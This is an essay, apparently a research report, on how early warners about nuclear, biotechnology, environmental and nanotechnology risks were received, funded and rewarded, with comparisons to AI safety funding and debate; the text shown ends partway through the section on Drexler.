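Large foundations moved into nuclear security in the 1980s, when millions of Americans supported a freeze on new weapons. The MacArthur Foundation began funding this work in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Szilard, Franck, Oppenheimer and Rabinowitch were all dead by then. MacArthur paid for policy studies, fellowships, public education and contacts with Soviet experts. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports a total of roughly $550 million in nearly 2,000 grants, although the sums on its *Nuclear Challenges* page add up to $590 million.

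In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear work. Its programme had aimed to end the production of new material for bombs, but a review had found no clear route to that goal. The foundation made a last round of grants worth about $30 million and stopped at the end of 2023. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists the Federation of American Scientists among the recipients, so some of the money eventually went to an organisation that came out of the 1945 movement and outlived its founders.

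Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated private funding for nuclear security at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million. She expected the total to fall only to around $42 million after MacArthur left, because Longview Philanthropy, which also directs money to AI safety, planned to give about $10 million a year. Toma, a nuclear expert, was appealing for more donors, but in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees also described nuclear security as the hardest hit of the fields MacArthur was leaving. No newer total seems to exist. Toma's $47 million is about a twelfth of what Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025.

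The danger of nuclear war had not fallen in line with the funding. Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons while MacArthur was making its last grants, and the foundation did not reverse its decision to leave the field. It left because it doubted its grants could achieve their goal. That is a sensible concern for a donor, but it is little evidence of how likely a nuclear war is.

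### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Secrecy made warning much harder in 1945 than it is now. Franck's group could not legally tell the public that the bomb existed, and nine years later the government could end Oppenheimer's influence by withdrawing his security clearance. An AI researcher who falls out with an employer can usually publish, join a competitor or ask a donor for money. Gofman had far fewer options, because the federal government paid for nearly all radiation research.

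After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, nobody could dismiss atomic bombs as science fiction, and within months Congress was debating who should control them. This gave the atomic scientists a great advantage over people who worry about AI, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who spent more than a decade arguing about whether the danger from AI was real.

The dispute over low-dose radiation is a closer parallel to the debate about AI risk than Hiroshima is. No one could identify which cancers the low doses had caused, so both sides had to extrapolate from much larger doses, and the official estimates kept changing for forty years. People who forecast the behaviour of future AI systems extrapolate in the other direction, from weaker systems to stronger ones, and they have no equivalent of the long medical studies of bomb survivors. If the radiation dispute is any guide,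 warnings that look foolish now could look reasonable a decade later.

The AEC's conflict of interest also has a close parallel at AI companies, which employ many of the researchers who judge whether their products are dangerous. A manager who breaks up an inconvenient team can always give the budget as the reason. Even with complete access to the AEC's records, Walker could not establish who had decided to take away Tamplin's staff. An outsider investigating a similar case at a private company would have much less evidence.

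AI safety is even more vulnerable to losing one donor than nuclear security was. MacArthur provided about a third of private nuclear security funding before it left the field, while Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the AI safety funding that Manifund counted for 2025.

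## Who gained when the risks of biotechnology drew public money?

Unlike Franck's group in 1945, the biologists who worried about gene splicing could publish their fears. Some of them had just made the discoveries that worried them. In November 1969, Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single gene from a bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that they warned the public about the possible harms of genetically manipulating human beings instead of promoting their achievement. Beckwith was close to Science for the People, a group of left-wing Boston scientists who argued about who would profit from research and who would suffer from it.

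A narrower worry did more to change laboratory work. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer class that she next planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but Mertz told him she would not continue, and a few months later he dropped the experiment.

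Berg also described the plan to students at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people drank beer and argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such things. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, but he "couldn't get a word in edgewise", according to an account quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

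In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to copy animal genes inside bacteria. The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to postpone some experiments of this kind until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many researchers protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

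### What Asilomar left out

The meeting dealt with accidents. It largely ignored the alteration of human beings, which had worried Beckwith and the students in Sicily, and did not address military uses or who would own the technology. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend, although the treaty banning those weapons came into force only a month later. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg asking about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, quotes his letter and traces how American attention then moved from the ethics of changing people to regulating laboratories.

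There was a good case for the narrow agenda, since biologists could agree in four days on which experiments needed sealed rooms but would probably never have agreed on whether anyone should alter human genes. But they also chose the question on which they were the experts, and a meeting about ownership would have been awkward for some of them. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the letter appeared, and had named as inventors two of the letter's signers, Cohen and Boyer.

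Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and became rich when it went public in 1980. As with the founders of AI companies, his fortune came from the technology, not the warning. Stanford argued that owning the patent would help it enforce safe practice. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and notes that researchers at Boyer's university broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

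Other signatories also prospered. By 1980 four of the eleven had Nobel Prizes, all for research. Berg's was partly for SV40 experiments he continued after giving up the one that alarmed Pollack. Mertz did less well. Because she had stopped, others did the first cloning experiments, and senior scientists got the patent. She also had her own doubts about genetic engineering and left for England after her doctorate to work on tumour viruses, so she lost credit partly by her own choice. Still, whoever starts a voluntary pause first loses the most from it, and she had stopped three years before her professor asked everyone else to.

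The best-known critics of the research were prominent scientists whom the profession could not easily ignore. Erwin Chargaff, a retired Columbia biochemist, had made measurements that helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA. George Wald of Harvard had a Nobel Prize and wanted to ban the research at Harvard and MIT. Robert Sinsheimer of Caltech feared the consequences of breaching the natural barriers between species. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Watson calling such critics "kooks" and "incompetents". Watson had signed the 1974 letter himself but soon decided that the danger was exaggerated.

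The critics lost most of the argument, but this did not end their careers. Chargaff had already retired and Wald was about to. Sinsheimer became head of the University of California's Santa Cruz campus, where in 1985 he held one of the first meetings on sequencing the human genome. Beckwith stayed at Harvard. But the critics did not get the credit for acting responsibly. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* complained that the press was praising a small group of research directors who had previously advertised only the rewards of their work. The article proposed five or ten years of slow, cautious research, on the grounds that the benefits would be worth just as much in 25 years as in 20, though patients who expected to die in between might have disagreed.

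### A budget for ethics

Thirteen years after Asilomar, Watson funded the study of questions it had avoided. In October 1988 he had just taken charge of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) share of the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and read all human DNA. When a reporter asked about ethics at a press conference, he announced on the spot that he would spend part of the budget on studying the project's social effects. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, says that this surprised Congress as much as it did other scientists. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag, the official asked, "Why put the cat on TV?"

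The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its share of the NIH genome budget rose from 3% at the start to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts its spending at $1.57 million in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020, and ELSIhub (2024) gives $23.53 million for 2023. Though small for a science agency, these sums are very large for ethicists. By September 1991 the programme had funded 25 research projects and ten conferences, and it later funded university centres and training for young scholars. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and South Korea set up similar programmes. Most of the beneficiaries were academics in law, philosophy and social science, many of whom had never publicly pressed a concern about genetics.

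Critics said the money would buy off people who might otherwise cause trouble. The Council for Responsible Genetics, which had grown out of the fight over gene splicing, refused to apply for any. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, said she heard Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", headed by the former child star Shirley Temple. He may have been joking, and Andrews told the story after falling out with the programme, but the remark fits what some insiders believed, that Watson spent the money so he could get on with the science.

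Juengst, who ran the programme at the NIH until 1994, accepts that it could not examine whether the genome project was worth its cost. He also quotes the geneticist Eric Lander, who, when asked whether the project would distort research in molecular biology, said it was much more likely to distort bioethics. But Juengst denies that the money silenced anyone. He argues that officials had little control over the results because scholars chose their own topics and other scholars judged the applications. He names several grantees who later criticised the project's assumptions, including the historian Lily Kay and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin. He adds that scholars who are refused grants, or who refuse to apply, have biases too.

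His examples are convincing about books, but the working group, which tried to influence policy, had less freedom. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned, and her temporary replacement, Troy Duster, asked why the split between science and its social consequences should be 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned a review, the remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The committees that replaced it mostly advised on grants. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group or its policy work simply moved to other government committees.

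Dolan and her co-authors also credit ELSI research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the Supreme Court's decision against patents on natural human genes. They work in the field that the programme built, so they have a reason to be generous, but a purely decorative programme would not have produced a draft privacy law or advice on health insurance. The money seems to have tamed criticism mainly by steering scholars towards questions such as how society should use genetic tests. The NIH did not offer grants to study whether the country should spend billions on something else.

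### How bioethicists displaced theologians

In his 2002 book *Playing God?*, the sociologist John Evans describes who lost from this kind of support. He used citation patterns to trace the American debate over human genetic engineering from the 1950s. Scientists began the debate by talking boldly about improving the species. In the mid-1960s theologians challenged them about the purpose of such improvements, and the public took an interest. The scientists feared that legislators would restrict their research, so they limited their stated goals to curing disease and steered the debate into government advisory commissions.

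Evans argues that commissions need a different kind of argument from the one theologians make. A theologian might ask whether perfecting human beings is a proper goal at all. An official deciding whether to approve an experiment needs settled goals, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices, and wants to know whether the experiment meets them. A new profession, bioethics, grew up to answer the official's question. In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, Evans says that theologians lost their place because they wanted to debate goals, not because they talked about God, since many had already switched to secular language. He cites a commission in the early 1980s that interpreted the worry about "playing God" as a worry about safety.

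When the argument over biotechnology started, theologians had standing and the profession of bioethics barely existed. Bioethicists displaced the theologians because they could supply what government agencies needed. This is close to the reverse of the usual complaint, which is that latecomers with standing displace the people who came before them.

Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, objects that Evans gets this result partly by definition, because he excludes anyone who argues about ultimate goals from bioethics. That rules out Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council. Wolpe, a bioethicist himself, also thinks commissions in a democracy should leave ultimate goals to churches and newspapers. Ritola, in *Playing God?*, adds that applied ethics was growing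 anyway, and that nobody has defined "playing God" clearly enough to base an argument on it.

Theologians also kept some influence without seats on the commissions. In June 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians signed a letter organised by the activist Jeremy Rifkin against altering genes that people pass on to their children. Two days later a senator had the full text entered in the Congressional Record. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how three members of an NIH working group drafted a paragraph on the subject over lunch in April 1985. In it the agency declined to consider such experiments for the time being, and the paragraph guided its policy until 2019. The signatories got most of what they had asked for, though they were not solely responsible, because the NIH also had safety reasons.

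### The anthrax money

Before 2001 few institutions paid for civilian defence against biological weapons. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for the subject at Johns Hopkins University in 1998, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding such work in 2000. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, spent $33 million on biodefence that year, under 2% of its budget.

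In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The government soon put Henderson in charge of a new office of public health preparedness, so at least one person who had warned early was rewarded quickly, though he was already famous. By 2005 NIAID's biodefence budget was $1.66 billion, fifty times its 2000 level. Civilian biodefence spending across the government rose about eighteenfold between 2001 and 2005, to an estimated $7.6 billion. Boston University and the University of Texas won large new high-security laboratories, and more than a dozen smaller ones were planned elsewhere.

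Many microbiologists thought the shift in funds was a disaster for their field. Early in 2005, 758 of them signed a protest to Elias Zerhouni, the head of the NIH. All had received NIH grants or helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, by Altman, Bassler and colleagues, used counts of NIAID grants that Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, had compiled. The last column below adjusts these counts because the second period was eight months shorter than the first.

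| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

NIAID had pointed out the unequal periods in its reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It also objected that Ebright had counted grants from only four review panels, when 30 were handling work on bacterial physiology by 2004, and that searching for a word like "plague" finds many projects that do not study plague. It mainly argued that the biodefence money was new, because the White House had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research and another department would have taken the money if the NIH had not. NIAID's budget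 for everything else had still grown by 52% between 2000 and 2005.

NIAID was probably right that biodefence had not taken money from its other programmes, since the extra $1.5 billion was not on offer for research on ordinary bacteria. But its totals do not settle the microbiologists' complaint, because they include HIV, malaria and immunology, where growth could hide a decline in basic bacteriology. The number of non-biodefence research grants also fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID attributed to rising costs and a flat budget, while biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID came close to conceding that scientists were moving into biodefence, and said that researchers had always followed new fields. It also acknowledged using the new budget to pay for existing work on anthrax and plague, so some of the growth in biodefence was existing work under a new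 label.

NIAID gained, as its total budget grew from $1.8 billion to $4.3 billion in five years. Laboratories that already knew how to handle dangerous germs also gained. Scientists who studied harmless or common bacteria and did not want to switch lost out. Bonnie Bassler of Princeton, who signed the letter, argued that the public would lose too, because ordinary infections kill far more people than anthrax does. Beckwith also signed, 35 years after his first warning. The new laboratories also gave more people access to dangerous organisms, which is a concern because the FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory.

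### Mirror life

The newest biological warning again came from people close to the research. The molecules of life have a handedness, and all known organisms build their proteins from the left-handed versions of amino acids. In principle, scientists could make a bacterium from mirror images of the usual molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and natural predators might not be able to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least a decade away and argued against attempting it.

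Few of them were outsiders, and they included Nobel laureates, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and Tom Inglesby, who runs the Johns Hopkins centre that Henderson founded. But Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in a niche community, was also involved. It lists mirror bacteria among the recent work of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads its biosecurity programme and was previously director of research at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. His wider plan against engineered pandemics covers better masks, safer buildings, sensors that detect unfamiliar germs, and faster medical treatments.

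Coefficient's annual letter doesn't include a total for biosecurity, so its spending there is hard to compare with its spending on AI safety. Some of the newer private money for biosecurity comes from funders that focus mainly on AI, such as the OpenAI Foundation and BlueDot.

Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. Like Mertz, she stopped before anyone required her to, and she joined the scientists warning about the risks. Her name comes first on the *Science* article only because the names are in alphabetical order.

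## How were early environmental warnings received, and who was later rewarded?

People who warned about pollution usually had to stop someone else from selling a profitable product, whereas the biologists who worried about gene splicing could stop their own experiments. The sellers could also pay for lawyers, publicity and scientists. The table compares five people who were largely right about pesticides, leaded petrol and the gases in spray cans.

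| Person | Standing beforehand | First reception | Cost | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel Carson, pesticides, 1962 | Bestselling science writer and former government biologist | Huge sales; attacks from chemical companies | Personal abuse in the last eighteen months of her life | Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1980, after her death |
| Clair Patterson, lead, 1965 | Geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth | Dismissal by the lead industry's experts | Research contracts; a place on an official panel | National Academy of Sciences in 1987; Tyler Prize for environmental work in 1995 |
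| Herbert Needleman, lead, 1979 | Medical researcher at Harvard | Wide attention, then attacks on his statistics | Years spent fighting a charge of misconduct | Heinz Award for environmental work |
| Sherwood Rowland, ozone, 1974 | Professor who had founded his university's chemistry department | Ridicule from industry; support from the National Academy of Sciences in 1976 | Lecture invitations | Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995 |
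| Mario Molina, ozone, 1974 | Postdoctoral researcher aged 31 | The same as Rowland's | Little that lasted | A share of the same Nobel Prize |

Carson's *Silent Spring* argued that DDT and other pesticides were killing birds and fish and might be harming people, and it called for much less spraying. Velsicol, a pesticide maker, threatened to sue her publisher, and Monsanto circulated a parody about a country overrun by insects. But Carson had been a bestselling author since 1951 and lived on her royalties, so she had no employer for the companies to complain to. In May 1963, eight months after the book came out, President Kennedy's science advisers endorsed much of her case. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

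Others had discovered the damage Carson described, and much of her evidence came from geneticists and from specialists in medicine and public health (Frickel, 2004, *Chemical Consequences*). Two organic gardeners on Long Island, Marjorie Spock and Mary Richards, had also sued the government in 1957 over its spraying of DDT on their land. They lost, and Spock passed material from the case to Carson. Few people now remember the gardeners, but their evidence would probably have reached almost nobody without a famous writer to use it.

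### Lead and ozone

Early warnings about leaded petrol came from prominent scientists but did not keep it off the market. In 1925 Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson both opposed it. Sales had paused, but they resumed the following year. For the next four decades much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made the lead additive. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that ordinary exposure did no harm.

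Clair Patterson began studying lead pollution by accident. To date the Earth, he had to measure tiny amounts of lead in rocks, but lead from the air, dust and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the petroleum industry, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off a panel on lead in the air, although he was one of the leading experts on the subject.

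Needleman measured the harm by collecting baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. The children whose teeth contained the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least. In 1991 two psychologists whom lead companies had hired as expert witnesses accused him of scientific misconduct. Needleman insisted on an open hearing, and his employer, the University of Pittsburgh, found errors in his work but no misconduct.

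By then lead had almost gone from American petrol, and the average level in people's blood had fallen by more than three-quarters since the late 1970s. Patterson and Needleman deserve only part of the credit, because carmakers had begun fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of any concern about children's brains.

Rowland and Molina worked on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers liked because they react with almost nothing. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had detected them in air across the Atlantic and considered them harmless. Molina calculated that they would drift up into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight would break off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine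 atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published their finding that CFCs could destroy ozone in 1974 and called for a ban. An aerosol trade magazine printed a suggestion that Soviet agents were behind the campaign, and industry groups stopped inviting Rowland to speak. But the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Countries agreed on a treaty to cut CFC production in 1987.

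Of the five, all but Molina already had a reputation when they gave their warnings. None lost a career, but they did lose research money, access to officials and a good deal of time. Their biggest prizes came after governments had started to act, when honouring them no longer meant taking sides against an industry.

### The 2007 Nobel Peace Prize

Al Gore, the former American vice-president, shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize equally with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which thousands of scientists assess climate research for governments. Gore had taken up the issue early. He heard about rising carbon dioxide as a student from the oceanographer Roger Revelle, and he helped to run congressional hearings on it in the early 1980s. But he was also by far the most famous person the committee could have chosen for work on the climate. The IPCC had had official standing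 since two United Nations agencies set it up in 1988.

Revelle had died in 1991 and Charles Keeling, whose measurements from 1958 proved that carbon dioxide was building up, had died in 2005. The Nobel rules exclude the dead, but they would have allowed a third winner. The climatologist James Hansen had told the Senate in 1988 that warming had already begun, and he says he lost government funding over a 1981 paper. Sheila Watt-Cloutier, an Inuit leader from the Canadian Arctic, had argued in a legal petition that American emissions violated her people's human rights. Two Norwegian politicians had nominated her alongside Gore, but the committee chose Gore and not her.

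The IPCC's scientists received certificates thanking them for their contribution. In 2012 the panel told them not to call themselves Nobel laureates, because the prize belonged to the organisation. An award to an institution can therefore leave most of the individuals involved with little credit. In 2021, however, Syukuro Manabe shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for a climate model he had published in 1967.

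Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, and Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had begun. Meteorologists mostly doubted Callendar, but neither man's work was a neglected warning, because both expected a warmer world to be pleasant.

### How a warning became a discipline

Carson also introduced many readers to the idea that everyday chemicals might damage genes. Geneticists already knew that some chemicals could. In Edinburgh in 1941, Charlotte Auerbach and John Robson had found that mustard gas causes mutations, and for the next two decades researchers used such chemicals to study genes. Frickel traces how some of these researchers came to see the chemicals as a public danger and built a new science, genetic toxicology, to study them.

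In a 1968 article for general readers, the geneticist James Crow warned about chemicals that cause mutations. A weak one might slowly harm a whole population without anyone noticing. Or millions of people might use a product that everyone thought was safe, only to learn that it strongly caused mutations, which Crow called a "genetic emergency". He wanted tests for new and existing chemicals, a central database and checks on people at special risk. Insiders' histories treat his article as a founding event. Frickel notes that it was not the first to raise these issues, so its fame may owe something to social cryptomnesia, in which a majority adopts a minority's idea but forgets where it came from.

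The chief organiser was Alexander Hollaender, who had built up the biology division at Oak Ridge, a large Atomic Energy Commission laboratory in Tennessee. He toured European laboratories in 1967 to interest people in the subject, and early in 1969 he and a few colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. They advertised it in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals, opened it to non-scientists, and sought members from industry. Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later. At the end of 1969, about 16% of members worked in industrial laboratories, and their employers could expect to learn early what regulators might require.

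The society also taught people how to do the tests. In 1970 it helped to run a course for about twenty senior people from companies and government agencies, followed by a conference in Washington for which the organisers expected more than 600. Someone who had learned to do the tests would have a professional reason to care about the results. Entries for chemical mutagens in the index of the field's main journal rose from 35 in 1968 to 361 in 1972.

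Frickel examined the backgrounds of the 24 officers and councillors who ran the society in August 1970. About 70% were between 40 and 55, all those at universities had tenure, and most of those in government or private laboratories held leadership positions. Thirteen worked for government institutions and none for a chemical or drug manufacturer. Matthew Meselson, the campaigner against biological weapons, was vice-president. Frickel concludes that such people could risk activism because their jobs were secure, and that their connections made it more likely to succeed. Several belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, which helped to organise the conferences. Senators also asked the society for advice.

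The choice of target probably mattered as well. John Gofman also had a senior post at an AEC laboratory, but he attacked the AEC's own rules on radiation, while Hollaender's colleagues warned about products that other people made. They also had a practical reason to look for a new subject. Federal spending on basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and laboratories that had depended on radiation research were short of money. Wanting to protect their laboratories as well as the public does not make them insincere, and they developed new tests rather than just renaming old projects. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book, lists new money and new laboratories among the factors that helped the field develop.

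In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which included genetic damage among the effects new chemicals might have to be tested for. Companies now had to pay for the expertise that the society's members had been promoting. In this case the people who gave the warning did get posts, journals and research money, but most of them were already well established.

### Where the foundations' money went

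Campaigning groups had a different experience from the geneticists. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael, Brulle and colleagues, 2017) examined grants to American environmental groups from 1961 to 2000. Foundations favoured older groups that held conventional views and avoided protest. Over half of the money went to 20 recipients. In 2000, a little over 5% went to groups with alternative outlooks, especially environmental justice groups, which fight the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white neighbourhoods.

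More recent figures are similar. Dorceta Taylor and Molly Blondell of Yale analysed $4.9 billion in grants that 220 foundations made between 2015 and 2017. More than half went to organisations with annual revenues of at least $20 million, and less than 4% to those with under $1 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *New Study Underscores Longstanding, Persistent Biases in Green Grantmaking*. The Sierra Club alone received several times as much as all the environmental justice groups combined. In the Midwest and the Gulf South, a study by the Tishman Center, a research institute in New York, put the share going to environmental justice organisations at about 1%.

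The gap has narrowed a little. The Environmental Grantmakers Association's *Tracking the Field* (2024) counted $2.3 billion in grants from its members in 2021. The best-funded 3% of recipients got half of the money, down from 58% in 2015, and funding for environmental justice had nearly quadrupled since 2017. Grants mainly for health and justice came to $324 million, or 14% of the total. This figure isn't comparable with the Tishman Center's 1%, because it is based on what grants were for, not who received them. A grant to a large national group for a new justice programme would count towards the 14%.

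Foundations are not the only cause of the imbalance. The political scientist Christopher Bosso, cited in an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, estimated that about 25 large national groups took in some 70% of all environmental revenue, which includes members' subscriptions as well as grants. Large groups also employ the lawyers and scientists that a donor may want. Some groups may look moderate because they changed to suit their donors. *Maintaining Local Autonomy in the US EJM* quotes Brulle and Craig Jenkins arguing in 2005 that foundations' grant conditions lead groups to take up work they would not otherwise have done.

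Whether early warners lost out depends on the warning. The Sierra Club dates from 1892, so funders who prefer older groups are not favouring latecomers. The Environmental Defense Fund, which got nearly three times as much as all the justice groups in the Yale study, began in 1967 as a handful of Long Island scientists and a lawyer fighting DDT, and grew into an institution. However, local groups were already making the narrower claim that polluters put the worst sites near poor and black neighbourhoods in the 1980s, and the big organisations mostly took it up in the 1990s under pressure from them. For that concern, the complaint about latecomers fits the grants well.

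### How often are such warnings wrong?

Carson, Patterson, Needleman, Rowland and Molina were largely right, but historians mostly remember warners who turned out to be right. The same selection bias affects the best-known collection of such cases, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on various hazards to date the first warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the consequences of the delay. In every case in the 2001 volume, the danger was real and the response came late.

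If people issue 1,000 warnings and 50 come true, a historian who starts from the 50 disasters will find an ignored warning behind each one and may conclude that officials should listen more. But the officials had to deal with all 1,000 warnings, 950 of which were wrong. In a review of the book *Late lessons from early warnings*, published under the same title, Maynard similarly complained that the contributors clearly felt regulators often get things wrong, but that nobody knows how often they get things right.

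Needleman co-wrote the second volume's chapter on leaded petrol, according to the European Environment Agency's list of contents. That choice of contributor raises another difficulty, because although few people knew the story better, he was describing a dispute in which he had been one of the main parties.

For the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but none proved suitable. The second volume therefore included Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms, which gives a verdict on each one. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

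| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

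DDT, pesticides in general and global warming all appear among the real risks. Four false alarms out of 88 is under 5%, but the percentage depends heavily on which cases are left out. Of the 32 alarms judged simply "real" or "false", four were false, or one in eight. Adding all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to 15 out of 43, about a third, but that is an overestimate because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

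Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, who were looking for the most embarrassing examples they could find. That so many of their examples turned out to be real or unsettled weakens their case. But the examples critics chose are not a fair sample of all warnings, and two of the four false alarms, swine flu and a blight on maize, were not about a technology.

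The verdicts are open to dispute. The review first appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), and the same journal published a reply that year, *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. At least one entry supports his objection, since the list classes monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, although American food regulators regard it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

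Prizes are also not a reliable sign that a warning was right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. Ehrlich kept his post at Stanford, and he and his wife and collaborator, Anne, won both the Heinz Award, which Needleman also received, and the Tyler Prize, which Patterson also received.

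## How did the people who popularised nanotechnology lose their place in it?

Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous and warned that it could destroy life on Earth. Governments later spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but hardly any of it on the kind he had proposed. Leading scientists in the field told the public that his machines, and the danger he saw in them, were fantasies.

Drexler began thinking about molecular machines in 1977, as a student at MIT. Living cells are full of such machines, including ribosomes, which make proteins by joining small molecules in the order that a gene specifies. Drexler thought engineers could design an "assembler", a device that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. By repeating this step, it could build an object with every atom in its planned place. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes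 his approach as essentially mechanical, with tiny cogs and gears made from hard materials like diamond.

An assembler could also build another assembler. This would make the technology useful, because one microscopic machine could never build a car, but eighty rounds of doubling would produce more than a trillion trillion machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler promised clean factories, much longer lives and settlements in space, but he also warned that self-replicating machines might escape control and consume everything alive, leaving only "grey goo". The science writer Philip Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, cites an estimate that the destruction would take three or four hours. Drexler considered the technology inevitable, so he wanted society to prepare for it and regulate it, not ban it.

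### How scientists took over the word

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced what Americans meant by "nanotechnology" between 1986 and 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists, and drew on 52 Foresight Institute newsletters, 262 items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings, and 327 news stories. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to teach the public about the promise and dangers of molecular machines. The evidence for the earliest years comes mainly from the futurists, because the *Science* items start in 1991 and the hearings in 1992.

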